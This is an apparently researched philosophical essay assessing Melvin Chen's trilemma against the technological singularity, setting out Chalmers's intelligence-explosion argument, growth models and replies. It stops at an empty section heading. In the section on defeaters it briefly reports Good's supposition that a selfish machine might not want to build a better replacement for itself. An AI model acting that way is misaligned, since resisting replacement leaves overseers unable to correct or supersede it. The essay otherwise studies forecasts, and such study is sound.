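# Trilemma arguments against the intelligence explosion, and how its defenders can reply

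## The argument for an intelligence explosion, and what a trilemma is

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far above human level, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Some critics argue against the idea with a trilemma. They say that there are only three ways to understand the claim and that each is unacceptable. In 2023, the philosopher Melvin Chen argued that the "technological singularity", the event that many believers expect, is a mathematical artefact, a claim that the data do not support, or nonsense. Judging such an argument requires knowing what believers claim, and their claims differ.

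The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the term. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computer scientist Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and finds an early version of the explosion argument in a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. Good introduced the term in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention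 that man need ever make".

Good's argument gives some reason to expect that each machine would build a better one, but it leaves open how much better and how long each step would take. Most of the later dispute is about those two quantities.

### Chalmers's numbered version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in steps, so that an opponent has to say which step fails. He used three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

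1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI arrives, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers supports the first premise with brain emulation and evolution, the second with how easily people improve most software, and the third with Good's reasoning. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use a different threshold for the outcome, requiring systems that far surpass humanity as a whole, which is much more demanding than surpassing the most intelligent person.

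Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He keeps the definition narrow because, if it covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would be the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of energy, money or other resources. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines are unwilling to continue. People may not want to build such machines, or may use legal, financial or military means to stop others from building them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he doubted that prevention could last indefinitely. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military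 academy, they agreed that the US government would not block the research, because a foreign power would then probably get there first. The machines might also be unwilling. Good (1962) had already remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better replacement for itself, and he proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger.

Because of the qualification "absent defeaters", a critic who predicts a worldwide ban on AI research does not contradict any of the argument's four lines. But the argument doesn't estimate how likely defeaters are, so a reader can't use it alone to judge whether superintelligence will in fact arrive. Chalmers concedes that resource shortages are hard to classify, because the boundary is blurry between a shortage that stops a system from using a capacity and one that shows the system never had it. He thinks this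 matters little. It matters more when critics argue that all growth eventually runs out of resources, because they could be either attacking a premise or only naming a defeater.

Two further kinds of obstacle would make the premises themselves false or uninteresting. Structural obstacles would prevent intelligence from amplifying itself in the way the argument needs. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, higher levels might exist but be beyond our power to build, or returns might diminish. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these. In his example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its maker, as Good's reasoning requires, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. So it is not enough for each machine to build a better one. Chalmers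 also needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

A correlation obstacle is a different sort of failure, in which a capacity such as programming ability would amplify itself without also raising the capacities people care about, such as doing science or making peace. Chalmers treats whether this would happen as an open question. Framing the argument in terms of correlated capacities lets him answer those who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, because the argument can rely on programming ability alone, provided enough other capacities rise with it.

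One can also accept that superhuman machines are possible without expecting an explosion. John Danaher's blog post *The Singularity* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012) places the possible views on a scale from no AI, through AI and AI+, to an explosion. Danaher notes that AI+ without an explosion could have many of the same practical effects, though perhaps less severe ones. In his version of the explosion thesis, each machine creates a more intelligent one only "up to some limit of intelligence or resources". A critic of this version must therefore show that the limit is low, since the thesis already grants that a limit exists.

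### Faster machines and cleverer machines

A speed explosion involves faster hardware only. Suppose that computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and that human-level AIs running on those computers take over the design work. After the first doubling the designers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, and the one after that six months. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument of this kind in 1985. The designers get faster but no more intelligent, and Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. He treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, since machines could grow more intelligent at a steady pace, or do the same thinking in less and less time. He adds that the two ideas work particularly well together.

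Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies explosions by which parts of AI development AI must improve. All three types involve recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In a software intelligence explosion, AI-driven improvements to software are enough to make progress accelerate. An AI-technology explosion also needs AI to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to improve chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, because its slow step is training a new model, whereas chip production has to wait for new factories. If software improvements were too weak to sustain the acceleration alone, one of the broader loops might still sustain it.

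### Three ideas that share one word

The word "singularity" covers more than Good's argument. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced it in this context in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book, by which time its meaning had shifted. In a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were conflating three distinct ideas, and he stated a modest and a strong version of each.

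He links Kurzweil with accelerating change, the idea that technology feeds on itself, so progress speeds up. In the strong version, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict roughly when human-level AI will arrive. Vinge's idea, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, is that the future becomes unpredictable once minds smarter than ours exist. The world will then become far stranger than most science fiction, and in the strong version nobody can foresee anything about it, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do would take a mind at least as good. The third idea, Good's, is recursive self-improvement. In the strong version, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits intervene.

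Yudkowsky observes that the modest versions support one another, but the strong versions tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is predicting events that are unpredictable under Vinge's strong claim. They are also assuming that the pace stays the same after AI replaces humans as the designer, which contradicts Good's strong claim. So evidence that a long technological trend is slowing counts strongly against accelerating change, but much less against recursive self-improvement, which could begin from a slow start.

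Chalmers also mentions a strict use of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. This use borrows from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero. Chalmers instead uses the word to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

### Three growth curves

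Whether a quantity reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how it grows. Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. The quantity can become enormous, but it is finite on any given date. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows as it nears a ceiling, tracing an S-shaped curve.

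The table shows three invented quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after five years. The exponential one doubles every five years. The hyperbolic one, 10/(10 − *t*) in year *t*, doubles after 5 years, then after another 2.5, then after another 1.25. The logistic one has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
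| 9 | 3.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4 | no value | 3.6 |
| 20 | 16 | – | 7.4 |
| 40 | 256 | – | 9.9 |

Someone who measured only in years 0 and 5 could not tell which of the three was under way. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the same data fit two or more incompatible hypotheses. Even in year 10 the exponential and logistic figures differ by only a tenth, which a noisy measurement could easily hide, but by year 40 the exponential figure is about 26 times the logistic one.

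Recursive self-improvement could follow any of these curves. If every machine improves on its maker by 10 percent and every generation takes equally long, growth is exponential. If the 10 percent gains continue but each generation takes half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic. If the gains shrink as they do in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, growth levels off, like the upper part of a logistic curve.

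### What singularitarians claim

Chen argues against singularitarianism, which he defines by two claims. S1 is that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon. S2 is that people ought to take deliberate action to ensure that it benefits humanity, or at least does no harm. He does not specify in either claim which sense of "singularity" he means.

One can argue for an intelligence explosion without accepting S1. Chalmers asks only that we take the hypothesis very seriously, and few people would call his "within centuries" soon. Many enthusiasts predicted earlier dates. Chalmers lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge's of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky's of a singularity by 2021 and Kurzweil's of human-level AI by 2030. Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed without the predicted events, though Yudkowsky had disowned his forecast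 well before 2021. These misses count against the forecasters' methods but not against Chalmers's premises.

S2 is harder to refute than S1. Chalmers argues that even a small chance of a singularity would justify thinking about how to influence the outcome, and Danaher would consider a 10 percent chance enough to warrant attention. A critic who only makes S1 look unlikely therefore leaves much of the practical case intact. To defeat it, the critic must show that the probability is close to zero, or that the claim is meaningless and so has no probability.

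### How a trilemma works, and the ways out

A trilemma is a dilemma with one more option, and each option is called a horn. Its form is simple:

- Either A, or B, or C.
- If A, then X. If B, then Y. If C, then Z.
- So X, or Y, or Z.

X, Y and Z are the drawbacks. The form is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. But a valid argument can still leave out an option. Tomić (2021) makes this point in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism* about a similar form of argument (either A or B; not A; so B), which can be valid and still faulty because its "either/or" premise leaves something out.

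Suppose a town has a crumbling bridge. If the council repairs it, traffic stops for a year; if the council replaces it, taxes go up; if the council does nothing, the bridge falls down. One way out is to deny that these are the only options. The council could ban lorries and keep the bridge open to cars while it saves money. Logic teachers call this going between the horns. Palomar College's *False Dilemma* contrasts it with seizing a horn, which can take two forms. The council may accept a bad consequence but show that it is small, since taxes will go up by only a few pounds a household. Or it may show that a consequence does not follow, because engineers can repair one lane at a time without stopping traffic.

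The critic needs the list of options to be complete and all three costs to be real and serious, while the defender needs only one good way out. But the defender must stick with the option they choose. A singularitarian who escapes one horn by saying they mean recursive self-improvement cannot then escape another by saying they mean accelerating change, because evidence for accelerating change may not be evidence for recursive self-improvement. And because an "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is, a trilemma's conclusion commits the defender to no more than the mildest of the three costs.

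## Chen's trilemma, premise by premise

S1 and S2 both contain the phrase "technological singularity", and Chen aims his trilemma at that phrase. He ranks it among the most obscure concepts in artificial intelligence, perhaps on a par with the soul in the philosophy of mind. No definition has won general acceptance, he says, and people who attempt one tend to lean on terms that need explaining just as badly, such as "intelligence explosion", "artificial general intelligence" and "superhumanity". He wants an argument that works however people end up defining the phrase. Lightly reworded, it is:

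- P1. The concept of a technological singularity has a literal sense, has a metaphorical sense, or is nonsense.
- P2. If it has a literal sense, the singularity is a mathematical artefact, which turns up in theory but probably never in nature.
- P3. If it has a metaphorical sense, the data fit rival hypotheses as well as they fit the singularitarian's.
- P4. If it is nonsense, S1 and S2 are meaningless.
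- C. So the singularity is a mathematical artefact, or the data fit rival hypotheses as well as they fit the singularitarian's, or S1 and S2 are meaningless.

The argument is valid. Suppose C is false, so that none of the three bad consequences is real. Then by P2 the concept has no literal sense, by P3 it has no metaphorical sense, and by P4 it is not nonsense. But if P1 is true, the concept must have at least one of these senses or be nonsense. A defender therefore has to reject a premise, or accept C and argue that it does little harm.

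Chen takes the literal sense from mathematics and physics. The looser, metaphorical sense covers any technological event or phase that will radically change civilization, and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. Chen uses "the singularitarian's hypothesis" in P3 to mean that technological progress will keep growing exponentially, which is not quite the same claim as S1. Someone could expect an intelligence explosion without having an opinion about long-run technological trends. So P3 could be true and S1 could still be well supported by something other than a trend.

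The table compares each horn with Chalmers's version of the explosion argument, which has three premises: (1) human-level AI will arrive before long, (2) AI+ will follow soon after, and (3) AI++ will follow soon after that.

| Horn | Sense of "singularity" | Cost that Chen claims | Premise of Chalmers's argument that it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | A point at which the speed or intelligence of machines becomes infinite or undefined | The singularity is a mathematical artefact and will probably never occur | None: no premise mentions an infinite quantity |
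| Metaphorical | A technological event or phase that radically changes civilization before about 2050 | The data fit growth that levels off as well as they fit continued exponential growth | None directly, though any of the three would fail if progress levelled off early enough |
| Nonsense | None | S1 and S2 are meaningless | None: no premise contains the word |

Chen's second horn comes closest to attacking Chalmers's premises. But the premise he denies there belongs to a different argument, the Argument from Acceleration, which says that technological progress has long been accelerating and will keep accelerating for at least several more decades. A plateau would refute Chalmers only if it came before machines reached the level in question, and nobody can reliably estimate the height of a plateau from data that a curve without one fits equally well.

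### Two limits on the conclusion

P3 gives the mildest of the three drawbacks, which is that the data also fit a rival hypothesis. C would be true even if this were the only thing wrong with singularitarianism. Many respectable ideas have the same drawback. When a patient's symptoms fit two diseases, a doctor orders another test and does not conclude that either disease is unreal.

Chen's own summary is harsher than C. He says the singularity in its metaphorical sense is "probably downright false" and recommends eliminativism, the view that we should drop the concept altogether. Neither claim follows from P1 to P4, but he has further arguments for both.

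Chen states the other limit himself. He grants that someone can be sceptical about the technological singularity and still allow that machines may reach superhuman intelligence. He adds that people can plan for the effects of AI without the concept of a singularity. In Chalmers's terms, a machine of superhuman intelligence is at least AI+, and Chen's wording does not exclude AI++. Chen does not say that such machines are likely, but anyone who worries that machines will become far more intelligent than people can accept C and be as worried as before.

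### Whether P1 leaves an option out

A borrowed word can acquire a technical sense when someone defines it, a possibility P1 leaves out even though "nonsense" seems to cover whatever "literal" and "metaphorical" miss. "Black hole" began as a figure of speech, but Chen himself, while explaining the first horn, defines a black hole as a region of spacetime whose gravity is so strong that nothing can escape, not even light. It would be odd to object that such a region is not literally a hole, or that astronomers who use the phrase are speaking in metaphors. Similarly, "electric current" likens electric charge to flowing water, yet an electrician who measures a current of two amperes is making a precise claim.

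In 2010, thirteen years before Chen's paper, Chalmers gave "singularity" a sense of this kind by reserving it for an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism. He calls this a moderate sense, between a strict one and a loose one. The strict sense involves infinite quantities and matches Chen's literal sense. The loose sense, in which ever more rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, roughly matches Chen's metaphorical one. But the moderate sense has no obvious place in P1. Chalmers concedes that such an explosion might not count as a singularity in mathematics or physics, and he claims only that the name is "not altogether inappropriate".

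Chen calls Chalmers's account "quasi-literal" and replies that Chalmers must either accept the literal horn and admit that nobody will ever observe a singularity, or accept the metaphorical horn and face the objections to it. This reply assumes that those are the only meaningful options, which is the point in dispute, so Chen cannot use it to defend P1.

He could also try to fit the technical sense into P1 by saying that a figure of speech becomes literal once it has a fixed definition, as "current" has. But then P2 is false, because a rapid rise to a very high but finite level of intelligence is not a mathematical artefact. Similarly, the infinite density at the centre of a black hole may well be an artefact of the equations, but astronomers have good evidence that black holes exist.

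Alternatively, Chen might count every meaningful sense other than the mathematical one as metaphorical. P1 would then be trivially true, but P3 would be much harder to establish because it would have to hold for every such sense. His case for P3 concerns people who project exponential growth. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of a self-improving machine under this horn, but his main objection is still that exponential growth may level off. He would need a separate argument to show that Good's mechanism fails for the same reason.

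Chalmers again defined a singularity as an intelligence explosion when he later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper. Critics can use much the same definition. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes the hypothesis to be that AI agents will improve themselves until, before long, they exceed the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude. He then argues that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis lack support.

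Thorstad's threshold differs from Chalmers's, which supports Chen's remark that no definition has won general acceptance. But a defender doesn't need a generally accepted definition. If one author uses the term in a clear sense that escapes all three horns, the trilemma fails against that author, even if others use the term differently or carelessly.

The kind of definition Chalmers offers also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions, which have to fit existing usage, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning without having to match earlier use. An explication falls between the two, preserving some central uses of a word and stipulating the rest, often to make a vague notion precise, as when someone declares that one foot shall be the present length of a particular rod. Chalmers's definition is closest to an explication.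 He preserves Good's mechanism, which he takes to be the core of the idea, and drops the requirement that anything become infinite. The fact that mathematicians use the word differently would be a fair objection to a descriptive definition, but not to his.

A definition can't make its object exist. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who defines a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being can be certain that raimexes are rational, but that doesn't show that any exist. Likewise, a singularitarian who escapes P1 by defining the word has given no reason to expect a singularity, let alone one soon.

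### Hanson and Humpty Dumpty

Chen considers one attempt to widen the meaning of "singularity". In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by uneven and dizzyingly rapid change. By this definition, singularities have already happened. Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has doubled about every 15 years. Growth therefore became about 250 times as fast with farming and about 60 times as fast again with industry, and each transition took much less time than one doubling had taken before it.

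Hanson thinks another such jump may lie ahead, most likely caused by machines that can do most human mental work. He says that if growth sped up by the same factors again, the world economy would take between a week and a month to double. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months, so his figures look too short.) He offers two rough guesses about timing. The hunting era lasted nine doublings, the farming era seven and the industrial era ten so far, which would make the next transition overdue. A comparison with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, suggests a date around 2075.

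Chen compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument" because he chooses it to mean that. Chen asks why Hanson doesn't just say "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" if that is what he means. "Paradigm shift" might also do.

Carroll himself, a logician as well as a novelist, was more tolerant. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis Carroll*, he saw no harm in giving words arbitrary meanings as long as the meanings were precise and agreed upon. In a passage of *Symbolic Logic* quoted in *Articles of Christian faith are Axioms*, he imagines an author who announces at the start of a book that "black" will always mean "white", and vice versa. Carroll says he would meekly accept the ruling, however unwise he thought it.

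Redefining a word causes trouble when the writer keeps relying on its old meaning. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) says that we may redefine "glory" if we like, but we can't then pretend that we are still talking about glory. He accuses the philosopher Michel Foucault of doing this with "truth", which Foucault defined as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaces "truth" with that definition throughout a passage of Foucault's, exciting claims about truth and power become rather ordinary remarks about social institutions. According to Shackel, a writer in this position can retreat to the dull claim when critics press him and return to the exciting one once they have gone. Shackel does not object to special terminology as such. He allows that another philosopher's unusual definition of "modern" would be unobjectionable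 if that philosopher used the word carefully from then on.

Hanson's article passes Shackel's test fairly well. If we replace "singularity" with "overwhelming departure from prior trends" wherever he applies it to history, he is still saying that farming and industry each brought one and that machines may bring another. The prediction that the world economy will soon double within months or weeks is just as startling in those words. Only his mention of "the modern singularity hypothesis" needs care, because there he is reporting what other people believe. He describes an intelligence explosion as one of the things they imagine, and he thinks such scenarios are unlikely any time soon. He notes that his own forecast does not depend on how fast machines become more intelligent. So he doesn't use the history of farming and industry to argue for Good's explosion.

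Hanson also did not invent this sense of "singularity" to get out of a difficulty. Twenty-five years before Chen published his trilemma, the abstract of a 1998 article, listed in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, connected the question of whether a singularity is near with a switch from a slow mode of economic growth to a fast one.

Other people could easily misuse Hanson's definition, though. Suppose someone argued that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity, that singularities therefore happen, and that we should therefore expect one in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Chen's charge would be fair against this argument, because the meaning of "singularity" changes partway through. The Industrial Revolution is evidence that growth rates can jump, but during it no machine designed a better machine than its makers could.

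Hanson's sense also fits awkwardly under P3. He reports that economic data from 1950 to 2003 give little support to the idea that growth has been accelerating recently, and he predicts a break in the trend. The objection that an exponential curve may level off therefore doesn't address his argument. His evidence has a different problem, since he is generalizing from two well-attested transitions and perhaps two earlier ones. He admits that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but he thinks ignoring the patterns would be foolish too.

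### S1 and S2 without the word

If Chen's target is a word, singularitarians can give it up and keep their beliefs. Hanson opened his article by predicting a "societal discontinuity" more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, without mentioning a singularity. He later said on his blog that this was a little too bold, and that his last draft had said only that a discontinuity just as dramatic as those two "may" follow. He could be more or less confident of the claim without needing the word.

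The same can be done for S1 and S2. For someone who means what Chalmers means, they become:

- S1*. Machines are likely to bring about, soon, a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one.
- S2*. People ought to take deliberate action to ensure that this rise benefits humanity, or at least does no harm.

The literal horn no longer applies, since "far above the human level" describes a finite amount. Anyone who believes S1* only because of an equation that reaches infinity would need a better reason, but S1* itself does not require such an equation.

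P4 no longer applies as it stands either, because the supposedly nonsensical word is gone. A critic could make the same charge against the remaining words, most obviously "intelligence". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci did something close to this in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complaining that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, by comparison with human beings, but he acknowledges there that the definitions make no sense unless intelligence exists and we can compare it across systems. For his argument, he proposes to measure it entirely by behaviour. A critic who thinks this fails has a serious objection to the concept of intelligence, but Chen's argument about the word "singularity" does not help establish it.

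The label "metaphorical" no longer fits this horn, but the need for evidence remains. A singularitarian who supports the words "likely" and "soon" in S1* by extending a trend has to explain why the trend won't level off first. Someone who means what Kurzweil means by "singularity" is in a harder position, because their restated S1 would be that accelerating technological change will transform human life within decades. Continued acceleration is then part of the claim as well as part of the evidence for it, so Chen's objection applies in full.

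The restatements differ between authors, so a reader who sees only the word "singularity" would not know which claim to assess. This is a good reason to follow Chen's advice and use plainer phrases, but not a reason to reject the claims those phrases express.

S2* changes less than S1* does. Chen already agrees that people can plan for the effects of advanced AI, so he and a singularitarian might support many of the same precautions. They would still disagree about how much to prepare for a rise too fast for anyone to correct mistakes along the way. The right amount depends on how strong the evidence for S1* is.

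## First horn: the singularity taken literally

Chen supports P2 with three examples of quantities that become infinite on paper. The simplest is 1/x at x = 0. The second is the density at the centre of a black hole. Density is mass divided by volume, and the volume shrinks to zero as the distance to the centre does, so the density there is undefined. The third is the speed of water running down a drain. Water turns faster closer to the middle, and a rough formula for its speed is s = c/r, where r is the distance from the centre and c depends on how fast the water was turning before it began to drain. Directly over the drain, r is zero and the formula gives an infinite speed, although nothing can travel faster than light.

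Chen says that when physicists meet an infinity like this, they may concede that nobody will ever observe it and that their theory has left something out. He thinks singularitarians should do the same. If they mean that the speed or intelligence of machines will literally become infinite, they have mistaken a quirk of the mathematics for a future event.

A recent argument about fluids fits Chen's pattern. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, describe an AI-generated argument that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The argument is that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can produce an infinity in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Even if it is correct, the equations treat water as continuous, so they stop applying to real water at the scale of its molecules.

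So Chen is right about the infinities. But his drain also shows that an equation can fail at one point and still be right about much of the process. Suppose the water moves at 10 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres from the centre. The formula then gives one metre a second at a distance of one centimetre, and it exceeds the speed of light only at a distance smaller than an atom. Friction makes the formula fail long before that, but the water near the plughole still moves much faster than the water near the rim.

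### The growth equation

Many models of an intelligence explosion use the equation dA/dt = kA^p. Here A is AI capability, k sets the pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the rate of growth depends on current capability. Doubling A doubles the rate at which A grows if p is 1, and quadruples it if p is 2.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^p and integrate. Write A₀ for the starting value. When p is 1, the result is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt). For any other p it is

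A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt.

If p is below 1, the right-hand side keeps rising, and A grows like a power of time, remaining finite at every date. If p is above 1, the right-hand side falls to zero at time 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1)). The left-hand side in this case is a negative power of A, which can be zero only if A is infinite.

The table shows what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| p | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Infinite in |
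|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 3 | 6 | never |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 12 | never |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 58 | never |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 148 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 1,024 | year 100 |
| 2 | 10 | – | – | year 10 |

The curve with p = 1.1 reaches infinity in finite time, unlike the curve with p = 1, but the two are close together for the first 20 years. By year 50 the curve with p = 1.1 has passed 1,000, and it is still 50 years from infinity. The size of p is more useful for predicting how capable machines will be in year 50 than whether the equation has a singularity.

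With p = 2, the solution is A = 10/(10 − t), the hyperbolic curve in the earlier table of growth curves. A reaches 1,000 at year 9.99, so all growth beyond 1,000 happens in the last four days before year 10.

Now suppose capability can't exceed 1,000. We can model this limit by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/1,000), which is close to 1 at the start and falls to zero at the ceiling.

| Capability reached | Year, no ceiling | Year, ceiling at 1,000 |
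|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 | 9.02 |
| 100 | 9.90 | 9.95 |
| 500 | 9.98 | 10.05 |
| 900 | 9.99 | 10.08 |
| Infinite | 10 | never |

The ceiling removes the infinity and delays the hundredfold rise by about 17 days. Capability still takes nine years to grow tenfold and then grows another ninetyfold in about 13 months. At its peak, the growth rate would double capability every ten days. People living through this would rightly call it an explosion, although every quantity stays finite.

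With a ceiling of 2, by contrast, capability would at most double. So the thesis depends on how high the ceiling is, but the artefact argument shows only that there must be some ceiling, or some other departure from the equation.

### How far away the physical limits are

Physics does limit computation. Chen cites the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a region of a given size and energy can hold. By his formula, a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres could hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. A one-kilogram storage device that holds 100 terabytes would have to double its capacity about 91 times to reach that limit. No engineer expects to build a device that does, but the bound still allows machines a million times better than today's.

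Chalmers accepts that relativity and quantum mechanics, or a finite supply of energy, would prevent speed and intelligence from growing forever. He replies that human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits, so machines could go far beyond us before reaching them. He adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound of intelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, agrees that physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict sense. But he thinks today's computers are so far from the limits that turning the planet's matter into the best possible computers would still transform the world.

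But the process may stop well short of the limits of physics. Hutter allows that engineering difficulties could stop it early enough that the result is no more dramatic than the Industrial Revolution. He also doubts, but can't rule out, that people are already close to the best achievable performance at reaching their goals. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack the information that some skills require. A defender who points to the distance between a brain and the Bekenstein bound has therefore shown only that there is room for an explosion, not that one will happen.

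### Solomonoff's series and Bostrom's graph

Chen thinks Solomonoff comes closer than most to a literal singularity. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the AI researchers speed up with their computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the running total 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... approaches four years but never passes it. After n doublings, the speed is 2^n times the original, and the time left before year 4 is 4/2^n years. These values match the growth equation with p = 2 and k = 0.25 at the end of each doubling.

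The series becomes physically absurd quite early. The tenth doubling would take about 34 hours, in which the machines would have to design faster chips, manufacture them and move onto them. But by then the researchers would already be running 512 times as fast as at the start. The objection that 34 hours is too short refutes only the tenth doubling and those after it. To refute the first three or four, which take between three months and two years each, a critic needs an argument about chip-making or about how much harder each improvement is than the last.

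In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the growth of intelligence itself. In his model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the optimization power applied to it (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by its recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). At first the effort comes from the project's own staff and the rest of the world. As the system improves, it contributes a growing share, and at what Bostrom calls the crossover, it begins to contribute more than everyone else combined. Chen points out that Bostrom's graph of this process has a singularity at t = 18.

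A few simple assumptions reproduce that date. Suppose that a constant amount of outside effort has been doubling the system's intelligence every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Set both I and the outside effort to 1 at the crossover, and let the system contribute effort equal to I. Then

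dI/dt = kI(1 + I),

where k is the old growth rate, about 0.039 a month. The next doubling takes about 7.5 months, where it used to take 18. Intelligence passes 1,000 times its crossover level less than a day before month 18, when the equation reaches infinity.

Chen discusses this model under the second horn, where he objects that exponential growth levels off. But when I is large, 1 + I is almost the same as I, so the equation behaves like the one with p = 2. Growth after the crossover is therefore hyperbolic, and the model belongs under the first horn. That horn's objection does little to weaken the model, because Bostrom himself says that the assumptions behind the graph will fail as the system nears the physical limits of information processing. The assumption that improvements keep getting easier at the same rate until then is more doubtful. If recalcitrance stopped falling at the crossover,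 the equation would become dI/dt = k(1 + I), which gives only exponential growth.

### Chalmers's answer, and Chen's reply

Chalmers combines the two kinds of explosion. In his example, every machine takes two years of its own time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If this could go on forever, there would be infinitely many generations within four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would exceed any finite level. He says such a process would truly deserve the name "singularity", but that physics won't allow it. He instead defends the moderate claim that speed and intelligence may go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time.

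Chen replies that "you cannot have your cake and eat it". In his view, Chalmers relies on an argument that runs to infinity but then rejects the infinity.

This reply fails because the moderate claim doesn't need the infinite part of the argument. Chalmers says explicitly that the self-amplification only has to last until it reaches superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, and each generation gains 10 percent, that takes 49 generations, and what happens afterward makes no difference. Similarly, someone can consistently warn that the water near a drain moves fast and deny that it moves infinitely fast.

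Hutter had already given the two claims separate names in 2012. He kept "intelligence explosion" for the finite claim and called infinite intelligence in finite time an "intelligence singularity". A system that reaches infinite intelligence must pass through every finite level on the way, so a singularity would involve an explosion. But an explosion need not lead to a singularity, so an argument against the singularity doesn't rule out an explosion.

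The assumption of 49 generations needs support, since the gains could shrink from one generation to the next, as in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. But Chen's first horn does not rely on this weakness.

### Growth without an infinity

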